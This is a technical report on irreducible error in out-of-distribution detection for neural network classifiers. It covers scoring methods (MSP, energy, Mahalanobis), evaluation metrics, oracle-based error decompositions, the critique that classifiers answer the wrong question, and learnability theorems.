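# Irreducible error in out-of-distribution detection for neural networks

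## What out-of-distribution detection is and what makes an error irreducible

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Most work on it concerns classifiers, neural networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Suppose a network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. It still returns probabilities for "cat" and "dog" that add up to one, and one of them may be very high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses this example and notes that the network may label the airplane confidently if the image contains the features that separate cats from dogs, even if it resembles neither. An OOD detector is an extra calculation, usually a small one, that should flag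 the airplane before anyone acts on the label.

Labelling an airplane "dog" does little harm, but *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) describes a more serious error. A patient has a disease that was absent from a diagnostic system's training data. The system classifies it as a known disease with high confidence, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

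An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. A developer has labelled training examples that are all ID. In use, each new input comes from the ID distribution with probability 1 − π and from some OOD distribution with probability π. The system should give every ID input its correct class and flag every OOD input. The developer knows neither π nor the OOD distribution, and in the basic version of the problem has no OOD examples.

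Whether an input is OOD depends on the distribution it came from, not on how unusual it looks. A photograph of a hairless cat may look unlike nearly everything else in the training set, but if it came from the same source, it is ID, and a detector that flags it has made a mistake. Anomaly detection, by contrast, is the search for inputs that differ from the rest, whether or not the distribution has shifted.

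### Kinds of shift

New inputs can differ from the training data in content or appearance. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, such as the airplane. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when the cats become cartoon cats or the camera adds noise. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these shifts as separate axes and gives an example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a vision system that has no class for bicycles. Night-time is a covariate shift because the system's performance can drop even when all the categories are familiar. An unknown bicycle at night involves both shifts.

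The two shifts call for different responses. No answer on the cat-dog list is right for an airplane, so flagging it is the only good outcome. A cartoon cat does have a right answer on the list, and a user might well prefer that answer to a flag. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that even within one type of shift, the operator might clean up one input, throw away another and retrain the model for a third. In most benchmarks, OOD means semantic shift, so the OOD test images belong to none of the training classes. The term can also cover covariate shift, in which the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes changes of style and adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model).

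Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. For a classifier trained on it, photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD, while images from CIFAR-100, a dataset in much the same style with a hundred classes, are near-OOD. There is no agreed boundary between the two. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who use these pairs, expect near-OOD inputs to be both harder to detect and more dangerous, and their unseen disease is a near-OOD case.

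### From activations to a score

Most detectors build on a classifier that already exists, and it helps to cut that classifier in two. The feature extractor, written e, covers every layer but the last. It turns an input x into a vector of activations e(x), the features. The classification layer then turns the features into raw scores, one for each class k, which go by the name of logits and appear below as fₖ(x). A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

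p(k | x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

An OOD score is a single number for each input. The detector compares it with a threshold and accepts the input as ID or flags it as OOD. Researchers have studied many scores, but three recur so often that the rest of this report relies on them.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the network's top class:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

It measures how strongly the network favours one class over the others, and a low value counts as a sign of OOD.

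The energy score, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

The energy score measures the overall level of the logits, with the largest ones dominating, and a high energy suggests that an input is OOD. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give the same MSP as logits of 5 and 0, 0.993, because softmax depends only on the gap between them, but the energies are about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with real images. One network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN photograph top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

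The Mahalanobis score skips the classification layer and works on the features:

M(x) = maxₖ −(e(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of the training examples in class k, and S is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score measures how far the input's features lie from the nearest class centre. Distance counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. A very negative score is treated as a sign that the input is OOD.

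All three are now older methods, but they remain in use as baselines. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP and tested it on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". The ODIN method soon improved on MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly perturbing the input. Then Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP detected 32% of the OOD images, ODIN 87% and the full Mahalanobis method 96%. The plain Mahalanobis formula above detected only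 55%. The rest of the gain came from perturbing the input, as in ODIN, and from combining scores across several layers. The energy score followed in 2020. Progress since then has been less steady than this sequence suggests. Li and colleagues (2025) still describe MSP as highly competitive on the newer and harder benchmarks.

### Measuring a detector

Two figures dominate the literature. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a score s that is higher for more ID-like inputs, a random ID input x and a random OOD input z,

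AUROC = P(s(x) > s(z)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(z))

AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input as more ID-like than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions if and only if one is an increasing function of the other. Because only the ranking matters, a badly calibrated score can still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. Real digits tended to score higher still, and MSP reached an AUROC of 0.90 at separating them from the noise.

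The other figure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Lee's figure of 96% caught is therefore an FPR@95 of about 4%. Papers differ on which class is "positive". Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, count OOD as positive, and under that convention FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

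AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR@95 uses only one, so they can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data, FPR@95 improved from 48% to 36%, but AUROC worsened slightly from 0.919 to 0.910. Neither metric depends on π, the share of inputs that are OOD when the detector is in use, so both can make a detector look more useful than it is.

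### The best possible detector in a small example

We can't write down the distribution of cat photographs, so we can't directly calculate how good a detector of non-cats could be. An exact answer is possible in a simpler example, where each input is a single number and the detector's designer knows both the ID and OOD distributions. In this example, ID inputs follow the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right.

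The best score is then the likelihood ratio, the density of x under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 in the theory of statistical tests: at any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues apply the lemma to OOD detection and conclude that the likelihood ratio is optimal for AUROC and for the false-positive rate at 95% alike. In the example the ratio is

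exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

which rises with x. A threshold on the ratio is therefore just a threshold on x. Since 95% of N(0,1) lies below 1.645, the best rule accepts x below 1.645 and flags everything above. An OOD input passes if it falls more than 0.355 below its own mean of 2, and that happens with probability 0.36. So the best attainable FPR@95 is 36%. For AUROC, draw one input of each kind and subtract the ID value from the OOD value. The difference is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, and it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1).

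No detector can do better, because the two distributions overlap. At x = 1 their densities are equal, so a detector cannot tell which distribution produced the input. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. For instance, accepting x below 1 as ID lowers missed OOD inputs to 16% but raises false alarms on ID inputs from 5% to 16%.

The example also shows the effect of π. If the threshold stays at 1.645 and one input in a hundred is OOD, the detector raises 64 correct alarms and 495 false ones among 10,000 inputs, while the AUROC remains 0.92.

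A designer who lacks the formulas but has samples of both ID and OOD inputs can still approach this optimum. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with enough data, a classifier trained to tell ID from OOD examples converges to the same ranking as the likelihood ratio. Their result requires the OOD inputs at deployment to come from the same distribution as the OOD training examples.

### Three senses of "irreducible"

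Whether an error is irreducible depends on what is held fixed, which can be the inputs, the network's features, or the data available to the designer. Each choice gives "irreducible" a different meaning, and the small example can illustrate all three.

If the inputs stay fixed, the irreducible error is the overlap just described. The 36% of OOD inputs that pass will pass under any detector that reads only x. Only a second measurement of the same object, used alongside x, could lower that figure. For ordinary photographs, this kind of error is probably small. People can easily tell an airplane from a cat, and Li and colleagues themselves say the task is not fundamentally difficult in this sense, since a dog is plainly distinguishable from a truck.

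Now suppose instead that the features are fixed, and come from a network that has learned to sort ID inputs into "small" and "large" by their distance from zero. This task doesn't require the sign of x, and the features keep only the absolute value. The best detector that uses those features accepts absolute values below 1.96, and 48% of OOD inputs pass. The best AUROC drops from 0.92 to about 0.86. The additional error comes from the network, not the inputs, and a designer could remove it by training a different network or using a layer that preserves the sign. No detector on the features can beat the best detector on the input, because the features are a function of the input. Logits are a function of the features, so no detector on the logits can beat the best detector on the features.

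To estimate this kind of limit, researchers train an oracle, a classifier that learns from both ID and OOD examples to separate them using the features alone. An oracle can't serve as a detector because it needs OOD data that a real detector lacks. The limit it estimates can change considerably even when the images stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors across 56 models and found that aggressive regularization in training, such as blending pairs of images, compresses the features and increases the overlap between ID and OOD inputs.

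The remaining sense of irreducible error depends on what the designer can find out. Suppose the detector again reads x itself, including its sign, but the OOD inputs may follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1), with equal odds. The rule that accepts everything below 1.645 passes 36% of OOD inputs in the first case and 99.99% in the second. The best rule on average accepts x between −1.96 and 1.96, and it passes 48% in either case. New features would not reduce this error, but a reliable hint about which side the OOD inputs lie on would bring it back to 36%. The network that dropped the sign also passes 48%, but the hint would not help it because its features don't show which side an input is on.

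In practice, designers rarely have even the two candidates and their odds. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which treats detection as a statistical test on ID data, concludes that controlling the rate of missed OOD inputs is impossible without some assumption about how the OOD distribution relates to the ID one. A model of the ID density does not remove the need for this assumption, because it supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Fang and colleagues prove impossibility results for distributions that overlap and, under further conditions, for distributions that do not.

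Fitting a detector to OOD examples from a benchmark helps only to the extent that they resemble the inputs it later receives. Lee and colleagues set the weights of their different layers by regression on validation samples, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines this practice of fitting to OOD datasets. Reported performance rises as the fitted combination becomes more flexible when the test images come from the same OOD dataset as the fitting images, but not when they come from a dataset not used for fitting. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from recognising one particular dataset.

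Authors often write "irreducible" without saying which of these they mean, and the same paper may use the word in more than one way. Li and colleagues, who argue more broadly that detectors built on ID classifiers address the wrong question, use it for one minus the AUROC of their oracle. This error is a limit of the features, so changing the detector cannot reduce it, but changing the network can. They report that it shrinks slowly as models grow. Strictly, the figure bounds only what a linear reading of the features can achieve, because their oracle is a linear classifier.

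Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, takes the irreducible part of the same argument to be the gap between an oracle and any detector fitted on ID data alone. This gap is a different quantity, closer to ignorance about the OOD data. If an oracle reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the best detector fitted on ID data alone reached 0.80, the irreducible error would be 0.05 on the first reading and 0.15 on Balachandran's. Balachandran contrasts this gap with an avoidable error. A detector for scanned documents scored 0.326, worse than guessing, because the class marked as OOD had been part of the training data. Removing that class and retraining the model raised the score on it to 0.911.

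"Irreducible" is also commonly used to describe uncertainty about labels, which is separate from detection error. Statisticians divide a model's uncertainty into an epistemic part, about which model is right given limited data, and an aleatoric part, about the label even if the right model were known. Paplhám and colleagues call the aleatoric part "irreducible data noise". A photograph that contains both a cat and a dog has high aleatoric uncertainty because either label could be correct, and more training data won't change that. The photograph may still be ordinary ID data. The likelihood ratio, which defines the best detector, does not involve the labels.

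## The view that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think the approach to out-of-distribution detection is itself misconceived, whereas most critics want a better score, a cleaner benchmark or a different network. A classifier learns to tell the ID classes apart, but its training does not reward learning what separates those classes from everything else. *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the version of the argument that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, limits this criticism to classifiers trained on labelled ID data. The longer version extends it to models of the ID density.

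The charge is one of substitution. Someone who wants to detect OOD inputs wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based score such as Mahalanobis tests whether the input's features lie far from the features of the training data. A logit-based score such as MSP tests whether the network is unsure which ID label to assign. Either test can come out "normal" for an OOD input, such as the airplane shown to a cat-dog network, and "abnormal" for an ID one. (The description fits MSP better than the energy score, which tracks the overall level of the logits, but Li and colleagues group the two together and find that both fail on much the same inputs.)

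The substitutes can still work, because distance and label uncertainty often go along with being OOD. Li and colleagues grant that detectors based on them sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. But a developer who has only ID data can't tell in advance when a substitute will work.

### Features the classifier never needed

To show the problem in the features, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on three of CIFAR-10's ten classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Plotted along the two directions of greatest variation, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', probably because whatever distinguishes a cat from an airplane and a truck also distinguishes a dog from them.

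The experiment proves a little less than it seems to, because the 0.537 comes from one detector and the plot shows only two of the 512 dimensions. An oracle trained on cats and dogs might still find a difference in the other 510.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) ran that kind of check on graph neural networks that predict physical properties of crystals. It sorted the crystals by rules such as "is an oxide" or "has a cubic structure", and for each rule used the larger group as ID data and the smaller as OOD. It then compared 15 ordinary detectors with two supervised probes, which serve as the oracle. For networks that predict refractive index or shear modulus (a measure of stiffness), the linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.60 and the detectors about 0.52. For networks that predict bulk modulus, formation energy or phonon frequency, the linear probe averaged between 0.49 and 0.50. It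 stayed within 0.02 of chance even where the ID and OOD crystals differed substantially in chemical composition, and neither probe could find that difference in the features.

Yu and colleagues suggest a physical reason. Refractive index depends strongly on the electronic structure that a crystal's composition gives it, so a network that predicts it must retain information about composition. Bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, follows fairly well from average bond stiffness and density, so a network can predict it after discarding other information. These networks estimate quantities rather than assign classes, but the mechanism is the same one Li and colleagues describe, in which training retains the information required for the task. Yu and colleagues add that a probe shows only what that probe can decode, and the features may contain more information.

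Some designers already act on this view. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) deals with systems that locate and name objects in an image. It takes its OOD score from the last layer before those that serve only the ID classes, on the grounds that later layers need not preserve what distinguishes an unknown object.

### Splitting the error of a distance score

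A distance score can fail even when the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, because the distance also counts hundreds of directions unrelated to that difference. Li and colleagues measure this fault separately from failures caused by information missing from the features.

They first measure the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on all the features, A(all). They then train their linear oracle on the same features and measure its AUROC on held-out examples, A(oracle). They call the oracle's remaining error, 1 − A(oracle), irreducible and attribute it to indistinguishable features.

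Then they return to the Mahalanobis score and give it some help. They pool the ID and OOD features and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They keep the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gives the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC, and call the result A(selected). The improvement over A(all) is the error from irrelevant features. A remainder is left over, and the whole sum is

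1 − A(all) = [1 − A(oracle)] + [A(selected) − A(all)] + [A(oracle) − A(selected)]

Suppose the plain score achieves 0.80, the score after selection 0.91 and the oracle 0.95. The total error of 0.20 then consists of 0.05 from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant ones and 0.04 from other causes.

Li and colleagues applied this to two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and two vision transformers (ViTs). All four were trained on ImageNet-1k, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which has photographs from a larger version of ImageNet in classes that don't overlap with those thousand; iNaturalist, which has photographs of wildlife and plants; and Textures, which has pictures of surface patterns. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the OOD images from the ImageNet-1k images. Selecting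 components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the ViTs it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

PCA is a crude way to select relevant features because it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by how well they separate ID from OOD. A better selection method could only increase the part of the error attributed to irrelevant features. However, Li and colleagues choose the number of components by the same AUROC they then report, which inflates the result somewhat. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* measured this kind of inflation for a score with one adjustable constant and found about half a point on ImageNet. Choosing among four component counts probably adds no more than that, though pooling the OOD features into the PCA may also add something. Together, these effects are unlikely to explain a ten-point difference.

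Irrelevant directions can greatly weaken a distance score, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the features have 512 independent directions, each with standard deviation 1 on ID data, and OOD features have the same distribution but shifted by 4 units along one direction. An oracle that scores inputs along that direction alone gets an AUROC of 0.998. A distance score adds up the squared deviations in all 512 directions. For ID inputs, that sum averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift raises the average by only 16, so the AUROC is about 0.64. If the score uses just 32 directions, the AUROC rises to about 0.88 when they include the shifted one and falls to 0.5 when they don't.

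Balachandran proves more generally that when the OOD features are a shifted copy of the ID features, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector with a single centre depends on the shift's length relative to the ID spread, but not on its direction. The oracle learns that direction from its OOD examples.

So the designer has to know which directions matter, and Li and colleagues find that these vary with the OOD data. In features from the smaller ViT, using the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but markedly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Methods meant to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone did not solve this problem. Relative Mahalanobis, which corrects the distance for variation common to all classes, helped the ResNets on ImageNet-OOD. On the ViTs, it gave little or no improvement and sometimes made detection worse.

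*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tests transfer with more networks and a better reader of the features. It fits a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet networks and scores it in two ways:

| AUROC of a linear fit on the features | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The OOD dataset being tested was used in the fit | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Only other OOD datasets were used in the fit | 0.917 | 0.747 |
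| No fit: a distance-based score using ID data alone | 0.891 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting to the wrong OOD datasets does worse than not fitting at all, which is a stronger result than Li and colleagues' argument requires. On ImageNet, most of the advantage from fitting disappears on a new dataset, but about 2.5 points remain, so different kinds of OOD images do have something in common there.

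The same work gives a geometric account. Each OOD dataset shifts the features in some direction, and a linear fit to other datasets points along their average shift. If θ is the angle between a dataset's own shift and that average, the fit keeps a fraction cos θ of the full separation. For the full features of the ImageNet networks, the average shift length is 3.55 and the average cosine is 0.49, so the separation drops to about 1.7. For bell-shaped scores, separations of 3.55 and 1.7 correspond to AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.89, close to the measured 0.989 and 0.917.

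### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Missing features also affect logit-based scores, because the logits are computed from the network's features. A separate problem with these scores is that a network's label prediction can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to where the input came from.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the thousand classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images and found that networks classified them with much lower confidence than other ID images, as they should. The images are still ID, but logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This was true for ResNets, ViTs and a very large network pretrained on internet images.

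*One Model, Many Behaviors* finds the same confusion. Across its 56 versions of a ResNet-50, MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an average AUROC of 0.907, but only 0.677 when the ID images were misclassified. Much of what MSP detects is evidently the network's own mistakes, since it separated correct from incorrect ID classifications with an AUROC of 0.848. For a detector based on distance to the nearest training features, the AUROC for OOD detection fell only from 0.891 on correctly classified ID images to 0.840 on misclassified ones. GRAM, which uses statistics of activations from many layers, scored 0.897 on both groups and was no better than chance at detecting misclassifications. So this fault comes from basing the score on the network's output, and other detectors can avoid it on the same classifiers.

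The opposite failure, an OOD input with a confident label, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. Larger networks fail in similar ways. For networks trained on ImageNet, every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried performed at about chance level on the "striped" class of the Textures collection.

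Hand-picked classes show only that a failure can happen, so Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the three OOD sets to measure how often it does. The FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for each of the energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the probabilities.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of OOD images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tries 21 detectors on each of several networks and reports the best result. With the strongest network, the average FPR@95 on other OOD datasets was 21.2%. On a new benchmark made from images in ImageNet's validation set, it was 65.0%, and no combination of network and detector got below 64.4%. The best detector was usually a relative of the Mahalanobis score, so the view of Li and colleagues that MSP remains hard to beat looks dated. Their general picture still looks right, because on hard enough OOD images the best of the 21 methods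 lets through about the same share as MSP did on average in their tests.

They also tested BART, a language model, fine-tuned on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its ID accuracy was 96.3%. For OOD data they used SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

| FPR@95 for BART | SNLI | QNLI |
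|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Entropy | 0.957 | 0.827 |
| Largest logit | 0.950 | 0.884 |
| Energy | 0.950 | 0.883 |

A detector that ignored its input would accept 95% of all inputs and get 0.95. At that threshold, these scores therefore carried no useful information on SNLI and a little on QNLI.

The two datasets don't count equally against the detectors, though. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the shift is in the style of the sentences, and a network that stays confident may well be giving correct answers. Many users would want that, and Li and colleagues make the same point about mild covariate shifts. QNLI is a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, so the unflagged inputs there are a real failure, although the numbers are lower.

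### Adding the two signals together

If distance and label uncertainty fail on different inputs, a score that uses both should do better than either. A well-known hybrid is ViM, short for virtual-logit matching. It finds the subspace in which the training features mostly vary and measures r(x), the length of the part of an input's feature vector that sticks out of that subspace. It scales this length by a constant α to the typical size of a logit and treats it as the logit of one extra, imaginary class. The probability of that class is the OOD score. It ranks inputs in the same order as

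V(x) = α r(x) + E(x)

where E(x) is the energy score. An input looks OOD to ViM if its features point in unusual directions, if its logits are low, or both.

Li and colleagues compared ViM with their own cruder hybrid, Hybrid-Add, which puts the Mahalanobis score and MSP on a common scale and sums them. On Textures, both hybrids noticeably improved detection for many networks. A pattern of stripes can get a confident label and still produce an odd feature vector, so the Mahalanobis score can presumably help detect such inputs when MSP misses them. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, Hybrid-Add had no clear advantage over its parts, and ViM did not consistently beat plain Mahalanobis or plain MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM helped the ViTs little, and the Mahalanobis score with components chosen using the OOD data beat ViM on every network they tried.

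In the dog example, if a dog and a cat give the same features, they also give the same logits, the same r(x) and the same Mahalanobis distance, so a sum of these quantities can't separate them. When the features differ, but only in a few directions, a hybrid has the selection problem again, because ViM chooses its subspace from ID data.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports more favorable results for hybrids other than ViM and Hybrid-Add. It counts seven of its 21 detectors as hybrids, and one of them, SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank across the 56 networks. But SCALE's results varied widely. It performed close to its best on the network trained with the original recipe, on which researchers usually develop such methods, and often did worse on networks trained with newer recipes. The pairing of detector and network explained 21%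 of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone. A hybrid can therefore be an excellent choice for some networks, but its designer needs OOD data to find out which.

### How far the oracle's verdict reaches

Li and colleagues say that no feature-based method can detect the inputs their oracle misses. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the oracle is linear and reads only one layer of one network.

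A linear oracle has a single flat decision boundary. Suppose a feature follows N(0,1) on ID data, and OOD inputs fall around +4 or −4 with equal odds. Any linear score then has an AUROC of 0.5, so half of the possible AUROC would be irreducible under Li and colleagues' definition. Distance from zero, however, has an AUROC of about 0.995. The Mahalanobis score is also a nonlinear function of the features, so in principle it can beat the oracle that is supposed to be its upper bound.

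This loophole seems small in the data that researchers have checked. When *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* replaced its linear classifier with a neural network with two hidden layers, the AUROC on the OOD datasets used in the fit went from 0.989 to 0.991 on ImageNet and from 0.945 to 0.942 on CIFAR-100. In the materials tests of Yu and colleagues, a linear and a nonlinear probe differed by 0.023 on average. Neither result rules out that a more capable classifier, or one with far more training data, could do better.

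The choice of layer is harder to dismiss. In one of Balachandran's tests, an oracle that had seen OOD examples scored 0.918, below the 0.940 of a Mahalanobis detector that had seen none. The oracle used a 77-number summary of how the network reacts to disturbances, while the detector used the network's features. A ceiling measured for one representation therefore doesn't apply to another.

Earlier layers of a network may hold information useful for OOD detection that the last layer lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses small auxiliary networks that re-express each layer's activations as a few active features. Adding intermediate layers to the final one improved detection on every dataset. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) also reports gains, but it trained the intermediate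 layers with an additional objective, which changes the network as well as the detector. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), which classifies images without task-specific training, a single intermediate layer gave only marginal and inconsistent improvements over the last one. Combining layers looks more promising than swapping one for another, but the designer still needs OOD knowledge, because the most useful layer in the autoencoder experiments varied between OOD datasets.

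Retraining can also move the limit. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) retrains classifiers whose training classes all come from one domain, guided by a second network. For a ResNet-50 facing inputs from other domains, the average FPR@95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with the Mahalanobis score and from 26.4% to 15.7% with ViM. The scoring methods did not change, so the improvement came from the features. New classes from the same domain, which are the inputs closest to Li and colleagues' cats and dogs, remained largely undetected.

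An oracle can also make the features look more informative about novelty than they are. If it separates photographs of objects from Textures almost perfectly, it may be relying on framing or image processing peculiar to that dataset, and the drop from 0.989 to 0.917 on unfamiliar datasets suggests that it often does something similar. The estimate of irreducible error is then too low, and some of the remaining error, which looks like a failure to select the right features, comes from ignoring differences that no one would want a detector to learn.

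Balachandran, who published one of the few direct responses to the argument, accepts the diagnosis and estimates how much it matters for detection. Across clean tests on images, documents and text, the oracle's lead over the best ordinary detector was 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers and mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for near-OOD classes. It was 0.29 for a text classifier tested on newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, a topic withheld from its training. An earlier draft claimed that the lead grows steadily as OOD inputs get closer to the training classes, but Balachandran withdrew the claim after noticing that the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation almost disappeared.

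## The view that no detector works without assumptions about the outliers

An oracle beats an ordinary detector because it has access to OOD examples. Several proofs show that a better score, a larger network or more ID data cannot, in general, make up for the lack of such examples. Unless the designer assumes something about the OOD inputs, the detector will fail on some OOD distribution. The proofs also identify assumptions that are enough, and a few of them are fairly mild.

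### What it means for detection to be learnable

Fang and colleagues ask when a detector trained only on ID data is certain to approach the best possible one as the amount of training data grows. Their first paper on this, in 2022, measured success by error rate, and the 2024 extension adds AUROC. The theory starts from a list of situations, called domains, that the detector might face. Each domain combines an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a share π of OOD inputs. The designer knows the list but not which domain is the real one.

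If we leave aside mistakes among the ID classes, a detection rule h either accepts an input or flags it. Its risk is its expected rate of error:

R(h) = (1 − π) FA(h) + π Miss(h)

FA(h) is the share of ID inputs that the rule flags, and Miss(h) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. A learning algorithm takes n ID examples and picks a rule from some family, such as all the rules that a network of a given size can express. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

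average risk of the chosen rule − lowest risk in the family ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every domain on the list, with the same ε(n) throughout. The definition compares the algorithm with the best rule in the family, so a detector can pass this test and still make many errors if the best rule makes many too.

In ordinary classification, a family of limited capacity is learnable whatever the distribution. For detection, however, Fang and colleagues prove that no family with more than one way of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged is learnable if the list contains every possible domain.

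### Overlap and the unknown share

For example, suppose ID inputs are a or b with equal probability, and OOD inputs are b or c with equal probability. The detector should accept a and flag c, so the only choice is whether to accept or flag b.

| Risk | 20% of inputs are OOD | 80% of inputs are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Accept b | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flag b | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The training data consist of a's and b's in equal numbers in both columns, so the designer can't use them to determine which column applies. Tossing a coin at every b gives a risk of 0.25 in either column, which is 0.15 above the lowest achievable risk. No other policy guarantees a smaller excess, even with more training data.

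Fang and colleagues turn this conflict into a test called the linear condition. It requires, for every π,

min R(h) = (1 − π) min FA(h) + π min Miss(h)

The left side uses one rule for both kinds of error, while the right side uses the best rule for each. The two sides are equal only if avoiding false alarms never conflicts with avoiding misses. In the example, the left side is 0.1 when π is 20%, but the right side is zero because accepting everything avoids all false alarms and flagging everything avoids all misses. When the list leaves only π unknown, detection is learnable if and only if the condition holds.

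The learner in this example would fail even if it knew both distributions exactly, because it still wouldn't know π. The overlap theorem therefore holds partly because the learner doesn't know how common OOD inputs are. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, define learnability with π known in advance and point out that detection can then be learnable despite overlap.

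AUROC doesn't depend on π, but the best ranking can still depend on which inputs are OOD, which the designer doesn't know. Suppose the OOD inputs may be either b and c or a and c. Ranking a as most ID-like, then b, then c gives an AUROC of 0.875 in the first case, the best attainable, but 0.625 in the second. Ranking a and b equally gives 0.75 in both. The designer can't reach 0.875 in both cases, because the ID data don't show whether the OOD inputs include a or b. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for pairs of OOD distributions that overlap the ID distribution in different places.

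### Separate distributions can still be unlearnable

For many image tasks it is reasonable to assume that no input could come from both distributions. Fang and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, detection is not learnable over the set of all such domains if the family of rules has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of the family's capacity, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

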